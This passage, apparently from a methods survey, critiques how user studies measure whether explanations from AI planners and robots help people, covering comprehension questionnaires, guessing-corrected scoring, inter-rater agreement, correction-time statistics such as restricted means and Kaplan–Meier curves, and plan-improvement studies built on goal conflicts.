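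An explanation may also tell people how to repair the error. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, the robot ended every spoken explanation by telling the person what to do, for instance "Hand it to me." Participants resolved more than 80% of the failures to pick up an object, whichever explanation they heard, because they could see the problem. Failures to place an object were harder to resolve. In the first round, 18% of people succeeded after the shortest explanation, which ended "Place it for me", compared with 61% after the longest, in which the robot asked them to use the part of the shelf it couldn't reach. The researchers think that many people understood that the robot was stuck but put the object on the wrong shelf. The longer explanation gave both the cause and a more precise instruction, so the higher success rate doesn't show that people understood the failure better. Satisfaction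 with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.29).

The planning studies vary in how much they leave people to work out. A participant who learns a package's true location can almost copy it into the plan, but one who learns a truck's true fuel rate has to realize that the truck will run out and then find the pump. A study that aims to test understanding rather than copying should correct the mistaken fact and leave the new actions to the participant. A second problem with the same rule but a different solution would be a stronger test, because copying the first repair would not solve it.

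People can also discover what an explanation left out. In the game by Ekpo and colleagues, novices who didn't know which key moved the robot in which direction could find out by pressing them, and room names appeared once they entered a room. Exploring could not reveal which part was the "Vornak". Success at driving the robot therefore depends partly on exploration. Success at connecting the parts depends more on the request, although a person may still guess correctly within four attempts. Researchers can estimate how much of a correction ratio comes from exploration and guesswork only by giving the same problem to people who have no explanation.

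## Writing and scoring comprehension questions

People can correct a plan without understanding it, either by guessing or because the explanation contained the fix. Comprehension questions test more directly what people learned, but the score depends on how difficult the questions are. For example, someone may be able to repeat a rule but not use it.

### What a question can demand

Take the participant in the delivery problem whose four-action plan flies airplane 1 straight to depot 1. They have now read that airplanes fly only between hubs. Researchers could ask them any of these questions:

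| What the question demands | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the explanation | Where can airplanes take off and land? | Only at hubs |
| Locate the error | Which action in your plan is the first to fail? | The flight to depot 1 |
| Say why the plan fails | Why does the flight to depot 1 fail? | Depot 1 is not a hub |
| State the repair | How would you change the plan to make it work? | Truck the package to hub 1, fly it to hub 2, then truck it to depot 2 |
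| Predict a new case | Truck 2 breaks down. Can the package still reach depot 2? | No, because no other vehicle can get from hub 2 to depot 2 |

If the explanation is still on the screen, people can copy the answer to the recall question from it, so the question tests only whether they read the explanation. The location question is just as easy when the display marks failed actions in red. Copying does not help with the question about the broken truck, because participants have to work out what the rule about hubs implies for a situation they haven't seen.

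A question about the planted error is useful only if the assigned model and the system's model give different answers. The answer to "Can truck 1 drive to hub 1?" is yes in both, so someone who ignored the explanation would still get it right. The broken-truck question is useful because an airplane could take the package straight to depot 2 in the assigned model, so a participant who still believes that model will answer yes. But half of those who guess will correctly answer no, so researchers should also ask for a reason.

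One question can also give away the answer to another. Participants who read "Why does the flight to depot 1 fail?" learn which action fails, which is the answer to the location question. Researchers can prevent this by showing the location question first, on its own screen, and not letting participants go back.

### An eight-point questionnaire

The fuel study in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* is a useful example because its appendix includes all seven questions. The versions here are shortened. In the questionnaire, "Rob" is whoever supplied the assigned model.

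| | Question | Answer format | Points | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What caused the errors in your plan? | Four options | 1 | Type of error |
| 2 | Why is your plan invalid? | Free text | 1 | Diagnosis |
| 3 | Do you feel you understand what was different in Rob's information? If so, what was it? | Free text | 1 | Self-rating, then diagnosis |
| 4 | What corrections does your plan need? | Free text | 1 | Repair |
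| 5 | Was Rob's error in the actions or in the states? | Two options | 2 | Location |
| 6 | If applicable, click on wrong or missing preconditions | Clicks | 1 | Location |
| 7 | If applicable, click on wrong or missing start states | Clicks | 1 | Location |

**Question 1** has four answer options: a mistake by the participant, wrong information, missing information, or no errors. The researchers had already told participants that their information contained errors, so the first and last options are easy to rule out. Choosing between the other two requires knowing that the fuel rate was wrong rather than missing.

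Questions 2 and 3 both test the diagnosis. "The truck burns 2 gallons a mile, not 1" would answer either one, so one fact can earn two points. Question 3 also mixes a self-rating with a test. A confident person may write only "yes", and a hesitant one may write "not really" without mentioning a fact they know. It would be better to ask everyone what was different and record their confidence on a separate scale.

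**Question 4** is the only one about the repair. No question asks for a prediction about a new case.

**Questions 5, 6 and 7** are all about where the error is, and the answers depend on one another. Someone who thinks the error is in the actions will probably click on an action in question 6 and leave question 7 blank. The fuel rate is also hard to match to one option. It describes what driving does, which suggests the actions, but it is not a precondition, and a participant could reasonably see it as a fact about the truck at the start. The researchers did not print their answer key, so readers cannot tell which answer earned the points.

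Questions 6 and 7 should not both apply when there is only one planted error. But the maximum score is 8, so participants must have been able to earn a point on each, presumably by leaving the inapplicable one blank.

### Points for guessing

Question 5 gives 2 points for ticking only the correct option, 1 point for ticking both, and 0 otherwise. Someone who picks one option at random can expect

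½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 point.

Someone who ticks both options always gets 1 point. A person with no idea where the error was therefore earns half the marks on average, whether they tick both or guess one.

This free point raises scores in every group, so it doesn't bias a comparison between two explanations, but it makes a single group's score look better. Scoring the same answers 1, 0 and −1 would fix this, because guessing would then earn zero on average. The differences between people would stay the same.

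Other questions add to the effect. A participant who has learned only that their information contained errors can expect 1 point from question 5 and, after ruling out two of the options, half a point from question 1. If blanks count as correct answers to an inapplicable question, leaving both click questions empty earns another point, bringing the expected total to about 2.5 out of 8 without any knowledge about fuel.

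### Choosing the weights

Four of the eight points are for locating the error, two for the diagnosis, one for the type of error and one for the repair. These weights can give a lower score to the participant who seems more likely to repair the plan. For example, one participant scores 5 by choosing the right options and clicking in the right places, but cannot describe the error or the repair in words. A second participant gets question 1 right and describes both the error and the repair correctly, but scores only 4 because they think of the fuel rate as part of the starting situation and get all three location questions wrong.

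The best weights depend on the purpose of the study. Someone who approves plans may need only the diagnosis, while someone who edits them also needs the repair. Researchers should set the weights before they see results, since they could otherwise choose the ones that favor their prediction. They should also publish the share of correct answers for each question so readers can apply other weights.

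Results for each question would also help explain why 11 high scorers in the VizXP study failed to repair their plans. If only one of the seven questions was about the repair, as in the fuel study, someone could score six by missing only that question. Some of the 11 may therefore have failed because they didn't know what to change, rather than because they made typos.

### An average with no comparison

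The 35 people who received the explanation in the fuel study scored 6 out of 8 on average. Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that the explanations "had a positive cognitive effect", but the average cannot show this without a control group score to compare it with, and the paper lists that score as not available. The explanation would have added 3.5 points if people without it averaged 2.5, but only 1 point if they averaged 5. Some people could probably have answered several questions without the explanation, since about a quarter of the control group repaired their plans. The correction ratios are much better evidence that the explanation helped, because both groups attempted the repair.

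The same questionnaire would work for a control group if the researchers removed the mention of "the explanation provided" from the second question and the mention of new information from the fourth. Asking everyone the questions both before and after the explanation would give each person a starting score, though people might then read the explanation looking for the answers.

### Marking free-text answers

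Vasileiou and colleagues marked the three free-text answers by hand as correct or incorrect. They do not report how many people did the marking or how often the markers agreed.

Some answers are hard to mark in this way. A participant might explain the failure by writing "the truck ran out of fuel". This is true, but they could have seen it in the animation, and it does not mention the wrong fuel rate. One marker might accept it and another might not. For the repair, "add a stop for fuel" does not name the city, although only city C has a pump. Markers need a written rule for such cases before they start, with examples of answers that just pass and just fail.

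Two people should mark at least a sample of the answers independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because markers who accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two markers each accept 80 of 100 answers and agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is poor for questions that are supposed to have a right answer.

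When a study compares explanations, markers should not know which group an answer came from, since they may be more generous to the group they expect to do better. Even with the group label removed, the wording of an answer may still reveal the group. For example, a participant who writes "the line was red" reveals that they saw pictures. Somebody other than the markers should remove such details before marking begins.

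### When most people score near the maximum

If most people get almost every question right, the score cannot separate a good explanation from a better one. This ceiling effect can also distort comparisons between types of error, because scores have less room to improve on easy errors.

In the VizXP study, whether pictures helped equally with the missing precondition and the wrong starting location depends on how the gain is expressed. Pictures added 0.62 points for the precondition and 0.70 for the location, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that they worked equally well for both. But text readers were about 2.5 points short of the maximum with the missing precondition and only about 2.0 short with the wrong location, so pictures closed 24% of the first gap and 35% of the second (gaps and percentages are calculated from the scores). Neither way of expressing the gain is the correct one,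 and with about 40 people in each group, the difference is too small to rely on.

An average shows only roughly whether scores hit a ceiling. In the fuel study, an average of 6 could mean that all 35 people scored 6, or that 26 scored the full 8 and the other nine scored almost nothing. In the second case, the questions could not distinguish among three quarters of the group. Researchers should report how many people got full marks. They should also try the questions on a few people beforehand and, if most of those people get everything right, add harder ones, such as predictions.

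### Answering first, repairing second

In both planning studies, participants answered the questions before they repaired their plans, so their answers couldn't draw on anything they learned during the repair. But answering questions can also teach people. Vasileiou and colleagues write that their questions ensured participants "had to think about what the explanation meant". Someone who had only skimmed the explanation would have had to work out why the plan failed and put the corrections into words just before making them.

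The correction ratio therefore measures the combined effect of the explanation and the questionnaire. Outside a study, dispatchers don't have to answer seven questions before changing a plan, so the explanation alone might lead to fewer successful corrections.

Asking the questions before the repair could also hide a difference between two explanations. The comparison in the VizXP study is fair because both groups answered the questions. But if the questions led text readers to work out things they had missed, the text group would have caught up before the repair began. This could be one reason why pictures improved the answers more clearly than the repairs. Kumar and colleagues do not mention this possibility, and their study cannot test it because everyone answered the questions first.

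Repairing first would create the opposite problem, since people could learn the answers while working on the plan. To measure the effect of the order, researchers can randomly assign half of each group to answer first and the other half to repair first. If the people who answer first repair more plans, the questions helped. The results of those who repair first measure how well the explanation works on its own, though with only half the sample. A simpler option is to ask only recall and location questions before the repair, and leave questions about the diagnosis and the corrections until afterwards.

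### Having people judge plans

Participants can also show their understanding by judging whether a plan is good. In a study by Chakraborti and colleagues (2018 preprint, presented at a conference on human-robot interaction in March 2019), 27 people played a game in which they commanded a robot moving through a building. Each person had 12 maps. A player's map could differ from the robot's, so a sensible route could look wasteful or impossible to the player.

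For each map, participants saw the robot's plan and could ask for an explanation, which revealed facts about the building that were missing from their own map. They then judged whether the plan was optimal, or passed if they were still unsatisfied. They gained points for correct judgments and lost them for wrong ones.

Chakraborti and colleagues show the accuracy in a chart. They give no percentage in the text, but they describe participants who asked for an explanation as "overwhelmingly" correct. In a survey afterwards, most participants said the explanations were useful and easy to understand.

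This design has several advantages over a questionnaire. Nobody has to mark free text, and 12 judgments per person reduce the influence of luck. The penalty discourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a pass earns nothing, a person who guesses between two options scores zero on average, the same as passing. Judging optimality also covers errors that lengthen a plan without making it fail, which scoring a repair only on validity would miss.

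But the result doesn't show how much the explanations helped. It covers only people who chose to ask for one, who may have been more careful than those who didn't. The study had no group that judged the same plans without access to explanations. Some participants would have been right anyway, particularly if most of the plans were optimal. If nine of 12 plans are optimal, someone who always answers "optimal" is right 75% of the time. Researchers should report accuracy separately for optimal and non-optimal plans.

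Incomplete explanations make scoring harder. On four or five of the maps (the preprint gives both numbers), a partial explanation could not prove that the robot's plan was optimal. A participant who accepts an optimal plan on such a map is right about the plan but has no good reason for the judgment. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether to score the judgment against the true map or against what the participant could know.

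*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) used a similar task with a control group. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which actions can have uncertain outcomes. Participants were given a preference among travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and judged whether a robot's route matched it. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and asked both groups the same questions in the same order. Both groups saw the route on a map and its estimated travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also saw one to three alternative routes and how they compared with the robot's.

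After removing seven people who gave invalid answers, the researchers had 49 people in the control group and 50 in the explanation group. They had two separate hypotheses: explanations would make people correct more often, and explanations would make people more confident. Separating these avoids the problem with question 3 in the fuel study and can reveal the most worrying outcome, in which an explanation makes people more confident but no more accurate.

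### Rating understanding instead of testing it

In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024) reported on participants' understanding but did not test it. Their program schedules a home's appliances and battery for a week to minimize the energy bill. Participants reviewed schedules for two fictional people: Alice, who works days, and Bob, who works nights and needs a more complicated schedule.

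The control group saw only the schedules. The explanation group could also ask how a schedule would change with an added requirement, such as running the washer at a different time, and compare the new schedule and its cost with the original. They had to ask at least five of these questions for each person. To measure understanding, the researchers asked everyone to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the schedule was easy to understand.

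| | With explanations | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's schedule | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
| Bob's schedule | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |

Neither difference was significant, even though the researchers used a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-values, to 0.11 and 0.34 (calculated). The abstract nevertheless reports that participants with explanations "tend to gain improved understanding". Satisfaction improved significantly for both schedules.

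Even a significant difference would have shown only that people found the schedule easier to understand, and they could still have been wrong about it. The explanation group also spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the control group. Much of that time was spent waiting for the planner, but a schedule may feel clearer to someone who has spent longer with it.

The free-text comments came closer to testing comprehension. In the control group, two people commenting on Alice's schedule and five commenting on Bob's believed that a cheaper one existed. The planner is designed to find the cheapest schedule that meets the requirements, so this belief suggests a misunderstanding. But others may have believed the same thing without mentioning it.

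Liu and colleagues could have tested this by asking everyone a question such as "If Alice also needed the dishwasher to run on Tuesday evening, could her lowest possible bill go down?" The answer is no. An extra requirement can only rule out schedules, so the cheapest one left costs the same or more. The explanation group could have learned this from whichever comparisons they requested.

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, participants who asked several questions had the highest comprehension scores, but they had also seen more information and may have been more interested from the start. When people choose which explanations they see, a question about a fact that only some of them saw would partly measure who had asked about it. Researchers can instead ask about a principle that every participant had the chance to work out, or record what each person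 saw and compare people who saw the same facts.

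## Timing the correction

Correction time shows differences that comprehension scores and the correction ratio can miss. Someone who takes twenty minutes to repair a delivery plan may score as well on the comprehension questions as someone who takes two, and the correction ratio counts both as successes. Correction time matters most in work such as search and rescue, where a late repair may be useless.

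### What the clock covers

If the clock starts when the explanation appears and stops when the participant submits a plan, the measured time includes reading the explanation, deciding what to change, and entering the change. An explanation can affect each of these differently. A longer one takes more time to read but may make the correction easier to find, and the total time would not show either effect separately.

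Researchers should record when the explanation appears, when the participant leaves it, when they make their first edit and when they submit the plan. The time between leaving the explanation and the first edit is only a rough measure of how long participants take to decide what to change, because they also think while they edit and go back to reread. The software should therefore log every edit, every return to the explanation and any time participants spend waiting for the planner.

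An unfamiliar interface mostly adds to the time spent entering the change. Someone who replaces the four-action delivery plan with the nine-action one has to enter up to nine actions. If each action takes 10 seconds in one editor and 15 in another, entering all nine takes 45 seconds longer in the second editor, regardless of the explanation. That difference is nearly as large as the 48-second advantage of the VizXP group, which used a different editor from the text group. Kumar and colleagues also asked their seven questions before participants returned to the editor, so some participants had probably chosen their repair before the correction began.

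Researchers can measure the editor's effect on correction time by having participants copy a finished plan before they see any explanation. The copying time measures how quickly each person can enter actions when there is nothing to decide.

Rummel (2017), in *Beyond Average*, statistically separates task time into a fixed "click time", which everyone needs to operate the interface, and a "think time" that varies from person to person. This works if people differ little in how fast they operate the interface. Beginners using a plan editor may differ a lot, so a copying task is safer.

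### Averaging only over those who succeed

Rummel notes that usability researchers consider it best practice to discard the times of people who fail a task. Discarding these times can make a helpful explanation look harmful.

Suppose that 40 of 100 people repair a plan without an explanation, taking 150 seconds on average. With an explanation, the same 40 people would average 130 seconds, and another 30 would succeed in 300 seconds on average. The explanation has helped everyone it affected, but the average among successes is now

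(40 × 130 + 30 × 300) / 70 ≈ 203 seconds.

The average has risen by 53 seconds because it now includes 30 slower people who would otherwise have failed. The error can also go the other way, because an explanation that confused slower participants into giving up would lower the average.

Comparing only the 40 people who would have succeeded anyway would solve the problem, but a real study can't identify them. The more the correction ratios differ, the less comparable the average times are. In the fuel study, 32 people succeeded with the explanation and only nine without it, so the two averages would come from very differently selected groups.

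### Charging failures the full time limit

A simple remedy is to set a time limit and count every failure as having taken all of it. With a limit of 600 seconds, the example looks like this:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People who succeed | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Average among successes | 150 seconds | 203 seconds |
| Average with failures counted as 600 seconds | 420 seconds | 322 seconds |

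The explanation now comes out 98 seconds ahead. If *tᵢ* is the time at which person *i* submits a valid plan, and *L* is the limit, the average is

(sum of min(*tᵢ*, *L*) over all *N* people) / *N*,

where anyone who never submits a valid plan counts as *L*. Medical statisticians call this a restricted mean. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as average survival up to a chosen time point. For plan correction, it is the average part of the first 600 seconds that a person spends without a valid plan.

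Of the 98 seconds, 90 come from the 30 people who no longer fail and 8 from the 40 who became faster. The restricted mean therefore partly measures the same thing as the correction ratio, and researchers should publish the ratio beside it.

The difference also depends on the time limit. If the limit were 1,200 seconds and nobody succeeded after 600, the averages for the same people would be 780 and 502 seconds, a difference of 278. Researchers should choose the limit before collecting data, preferably based on how long someone doing the real job would have.

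*Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations* (2022) reports a software experiment in which only about half of the control group finished two of the tasks. The researchers recorded the full time limit as the completion time for anyone who ran out of time, and note that the difference between the groups might have been larger without a limit. Nobody in that experiment submitted a wrong solution, but many people may do so in a plan-correction study without a test button.

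### The share who have succeeded by each moment

A curve gives more information than an average. It shows the share of all participants who have submitted a valid plan by each point in time. The curve starts at zero, rises with each success and ends at the correction ratio. The area between the curve and 100%, up to the time limit, is the restricted mean.

The curve also shows when two explanations help different people. Suppose explanation A leads 50 of 100 people to a valid plan at 100 seconds and helps nobody after that, while explanation B leads 90 people there at 300 seconds. With a limit of 400 seconds, A is better because its restricted mean is lower, 250 seconds against 310. With a limit of 600, B is better, at 330 against 350. The difference between restricted means can change sign in this way when the curves cross, according to *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical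 trials*. A dispatcher with only two minutes to spare needs A, because B helps nobody before 300 seconds, but B is better for one with ten minutes.

To draw the curve correctly, researchers have to distinguish the ways in which an attempt can end:

| Ending | What researchers know | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | The correction time | Curve rises at that time |
| Time limit reached | Any correction would have taken longer | No rise |
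| Wrong plan submitted | The attempt ended without a correction | No rise |
| Connection lost for an unrelated reason | The person had not succeeded by then | Needs a statistical adjustment |

Statisticians call an observation censored when it stops before the event they are waiting for, as happens with a lost connection. The usual adjustment is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to the running times of programs that solve logic problems. For plan correction, it estimates the share of people who have not yet succeeded:

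share without a valid plan at time *t* = product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all success times up to *t*.

Here *dᵢ* is the number of people who succeed at a given moment, and *nᵢ* is the number still working just before it. People who lose their connection are included in *nᵢ* until that happens.

A wrong plan submitted early needs different treatment, because the person has finished and will not go on to succeed. Suppose that four of ten people submit wrong plans after two minutes. Three of the others later succeed, one at a time, and three reach the limit. If researchers treat the wrong plans as lost connections, the estimated share without a valid plan is

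(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.5.

This suggests that half the group corrected their plans, but only three of the ten did. The calculation assumes that the four people with wrong plans would have succeeded as often as the six who kept working.

In medicine, a competing event, such as death from another cause, rules out the event of interest. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that when there are competing events, the Kaplan–Meier method overestimates how often the event of interest happens. Treating a competing event as censoring requires assuming that it is independent of the event of interest. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this assumption "untestable and unjustifiable". If nobody loses their connection, researchers studying plan correction can avoid the problem by dividing the number of successes so far by the number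 of people who started.

Researchers should still report wrong plans and timeouts separately, because the restricted mean counts both as 600 seconds. A person who submits a wrong plan after one minute probably believes it works and might carry it out, whereas someone who runs out of time at least knows that they have no finished plan.

### Very slow participants

Task times usually have a long tail, because nobody can take less than zero seconds but a few people take several times as long as the rest. In the earlier example, six people repaired their plans in 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 minutes. If the slowest had taken 27 minutes instead, the mean would rise from 4 minutes to 7.3, while the median would stay at 3.5. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back, would rise only from 3.7 to 4.6.

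Sauro and Lewis (2010), in *Average Task Times in Usability Tests*, ran simulations with data from 61 large usability tasks to see which average best estimates a typical user's time. The geometric mean had 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. Cordes (1993), in *The effects of running fewer subjects on time-on-task measures*, preferred the ordinary mean, which in his simulations estimated its own population value more accurately than the median did. The ordinary mean is the right choice for estimating the total working time an explanation will save. But Cordes warned that it is too low when people who exceed the time limit are left out, and using logarithms would not restore their missing times.

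Rummel estimates the median time for the whole group, including failures, by dividing the geometric mean of the successful times by the share who succeed. The six people above came from a group of ten, so the estimate is 3.7 / 0.6, or about 6.1 minutes. The actual median, with the four failures ranked last, is 6 minutes. Rummel recommends this method only when more than 60% succeed, which excludes a control group like the one in the fuel study. He also assumes that people who failed would have needed at least as long as the slowest person who succeeded, but a participant who forgot to add the final unloading might have needed only a few more seconds.

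A very long time may mean that the participant left the computer, or it may be genuine. Rummel describes an online test with 69 people in which one time of around 50 seconds stood far from the others on a bar chart but fitted their pattern once he allowed for the distribution's long tail. Researchers who remove slow responses should set the cutoff beforehand and report the results with and without the cutoff.

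### Trading accuracy for speed

People can save time by checking less. Without a test button, a careful participant may go through all nine actions of a delivery plan before submitting it, while another may submit it as soon as it looks plausible. If an explanation makes people overconfident, they may finish sooner and make more mistakes.

Instructions affect this choice, so every group needs the same ones. Researchers can also compare the accuracy of plans submitted at different times. In *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) recommend dividing the time into intervals and analyzing what happens in each. For plan correction, researchers would calculate the share of plans submitted in each interval that are valid. If only 5 of the 20 plans submitted in the first two minutes are valid, compared with 15 of the 20 submitted later,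 some of the people who submitted early probably rushed.

### Less time and less understanding

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, found that a shorter explanation saved time but left people feeling that they understood less. They showed 100 people, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, the same three maps, each with a robot's best route across a 10-by-10 grid. Each route came with seven versions of the explanation:

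- no explanation
- one move, stated without a reason
- one move, justified as leading to the shortest route
- one move, justified as leaving the most flexible future route
- every move on the route, without reasons
- a selective explanation, which listed only the moves at critical points, where the choice of direction mattered
- a combined explanation, which listed the critical moves and gave reasons for them.

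Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. A timer ran from when they opened the page until they had answered all its questions, so the recorded time included studying the map and choosing the ratings. Participants did not have to correct any plans.

The selective explanation took less time than the list of every move, but people rated their understanding lower. More people preferred the full list (57.7%) than the selective version (26.3%). Average understanding (*F* = 50.39, p ≤ 0.00001) and time (*F* = 2.9967, p = 0.0064) both differed significantly across the seven versions, but these tests don't show which pairs differed. They also treat the 2,100 ratings (a calculated total) as independent, although each person supplied 21 of them.

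Chen and colleagues predicted that the combined explanation would raise understanding. It did not, but it "greatly" reduced the time compared with the full list. They interpreted the shorter time as a sign of lower cognitive burden and concluded that contrastive explanations overall "increase understanding and decrease cognitive burden".

The time saving is hard to attribute to easier reading. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the full list has 49 words, while the combined explanation has 75 in the preprint and 91 in the published version (our counts). People may have skimmed the longer text. The times for the full list also varied widely, so a few very slow participants could have raised its average. In a follow-up, *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020) had the system adapt its explanations to each user's preferences.

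### Whether slow reading means confusion or care

A long reading time can mean that an explanation is confusing or that people are studying it carefully. Researchers can only tell which by also testing what people learned. The extra time was probably useful if it led to better answers. Otherwise, it suggests that the explanation was hard to use. Comparing the same person's times on different explanations is best, since some people read everything slowly.

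Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) made this kind of comparison in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants used an explanation to predict a software agent's next move in a maze. A complete explanation described all of the agent's behavior, while a contrastive one described where the agent acted differently from "Alice", a maze player whose simple rule participants had memorized.

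The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They subtracted each person's average time from that person's response times, and stopped the clock before asking how difficult the prediction was. They also removed responses that took more than two minutes, along with the same person's matching response for the other type of explanation. This excluded 8 of 204 pairs, and keeping them would not have changed the statistical results.

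People took significantly longer with the contrastive explanation than with the complete one, both when the two explanations were large and when only the contrastive one was. They also predicted fewer moves correctly with it, though the differences were not significant. When both explanations were large, they predicted 80% of moves correctly with the contrastive explanation and 90% with the complete one. When only the contrastive one was large, the figures were 72% and 83%. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people had to work harder because they were keeping Alice's rule in mind.

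## Measuring help when the task is to improve a plan

The correction ratio and correction time only work if participants have a faulty plan to correct, and many planning tasks contain no error. In these tasks, the person and the planner share a planning model, but no plan can meet every goal, so the person has to decide which goals to give up. In studies of such tasks, participants revise a plan several times, and researchers score each participant's best version.

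### Explaining which goals conflict

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, give the example of a parent who wants to take the children to a sports match, cook dinner and go shopping. The match and the cooking are both in the evening, so the parent can't do both. If the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the best plan is the match and shopping, for 4 points.

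Suppose the current plan includes dinner and shopping, worth 3 points in total, and the parent asks why it leaves out the match. A goal-conflict explanation would be that going to the match means giving up dinner. The parent then has to decide whether the trade is worth it, because the program that produces the explanation has no access to the points.

The program finds the answer by searching for conflicts. A set of goals is a conflict if no valid plan achieves all of them, but dropping any one makes the rest achievable together. The match and dinner form a conflict, but the match, dinner and shopping do not, because dropping shopping still leaves an impossible pair. To get a workable plan, the parent has to give up at least one goal from every conflict.

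Goals can also be preferences about how the plan works. In a delivery problem from *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), one goal is to keep a truck off a certain road, and another is to carry two particular packages in the same truck. There isn't enough fuel to achieve both. If someone asks why the truck uses the road, the answer is that avoiding it would mean splitting up the packages.

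Sometimes the goal a person asks about fits with everything they have already chosen, and the planner left it out only because nobody required it. In that case, the answer is that they can add it.

### Scoring the best plan reached

Participants first choose the goals that the plan must meet. The planner finds a plan that meets them or reports that none exists. Participants with access to explanations can then ask questions before choosing again. The planner does not optimize for points, though its plan may happen to meet some extra goals.

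The value of a plan is the sum of the points for the goals it meets. If *vⱼ* is the value after revision *j*, with 0 for an impossible selection, a participant who makes *n* revisions scores

best plan value = max(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *vₙ*).

Dividing this value by the highest possible value gives a share between 0 and 1, which researchers can compare across tasks. This measure needs no assigned model or screening task. It also gives credit for partial success, so the parent who settles for dinner and shopping earns 3 points out of 4.

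Researchers assign the points because volunteers have no preferences of their own about fictional packages. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that this contradicts the purpose of their tool, which is for people whose preferences are hard to express as numbers. With fixed points, a program could find the best plan by itself. The score therefore measures how well people use information about conflicts to reach a given target, not whether explanations help them decide what they want. A real parent might learn what they would have to give up for the match and decide that dinner matters more, but in the study this would count as a worse plan.

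### What persistence and guessing can add

When people are scored on the best value they have reached so far, extra attempts can raise their score but never lower it. Suppose a random selection of goals has a 10% chance of reaching a certain value. Someone who makes five random selections has a 41% chance of reaching it at least once, and someone who makes 15 has a 79% chance (both calculated). An explanation that only kept people interested for longer would therefore raise their scores by leading them to make more attempts.

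Krarup and colleagues unintentionally showed that random changes can improve a plan. To test their software, they had a program generate random questions about plans, such as why a plan used one action rather than another, and solve each problem again with the change the question suggested. The original plans for the harder problems were not optimal, and many of the new ones were better. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, a random change reduced the plan's duration from about 256 to 171 time units, or by a third (calculated).

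People can also do well by following a simple rule, without understanding the conflicts. In the three-goal example, a person who adds goals in order of value adds the match first, finds that dinner is impossible, then adds shopping and reaches the maximum. The rule fails when one valuable goal blocks several less valuable ones. In Fouilhé and colleagues' main task, the 19 goals were worth 37 points in total (calculated), and the best plan was worth 27. That plan gave up a drink with friends, one of only five goals worth 3 points, so anyone who insisted on keeping all five would have missed it. But in their practice task, giving up the least valuable goal in each conflict led to the best plan, which may have taught participants the wrong strategy.

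Explanations can help people search for a better plan even if they never learn why goals conflict. For example, they can ask, "Can I add any other goal?" But a parent who has chosen dinner and shopping will get the answer no, and will stop at 3 points unless they realize that they could swap dinner for the match.

Payment also affects how long participants keep working. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier paper by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues on their web-based study, describes a bonus of £1.50 for reaching 60% of the maximum value, £2.00 for 80% and £2.50 for 100%. A progress bar showed participants how far they had got. Many left after reaching 60%, when the next 50 pence would have required much more work, so their scores partly reflect what they thought their time was worth.

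Researchers can estimate the effect of blind search by having a program choose goals at random, or in order of value, with as many attempts as a typical participant. They should also report the number of impossible selections and the value reached after each revision and after each minute. At the end, they could ask participants whether certain goals they have not tried together are compatible. Correct answers would be better evidence of understanding than a high score alone.

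### Better plans in two problems out of three

Eifler and Hoffmann ran the first study of this kind with six planning researchers from their own group at Saarland University. The participants knew the explanation method but not the delivery problem. Only three could ask questions. Each participant could revise the plan at most ten times, and the highest possible plan value was 14.

All three people who could ask questions reached a value of 9. They took 6.3 revisions on average and asked four questions. Of the other three, one quit after five revisions, and the remaining two used all ten and reached 8.5 on average. The advantage is thus 0.5 points without the person who quit and 1.7 with them (calculated), so it depends mostly on whether researchers count that person. Those who could ask questions rated the explanations 3.66 out of 5 for helping them understand which plans were possible,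 but the other group had no explanations to rate, so there is no comparison for this rating. The higher value, fewer revisions and favorable rating all suggest that the explanations helped, but Eifler and Hoffmann warn that the sample is too small for statistical analysis.

In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues presented a much larger study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, at the ICAPS conference. They recruited participants on Prolific and collected 100 attempts at each of three problems, half with access to questions and half without. In Parent's Afternoon, a parent drives family members to activities and runs errands. Transport is about delivering packages with limited fuel, and Rovers is about collecting and sending data on Mars. People had up to 30 minutes for the scored task.

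The paper plots the best value reached over time. These are the p-values for the difference in average value between people with and without questions:

| Problem | Number of conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
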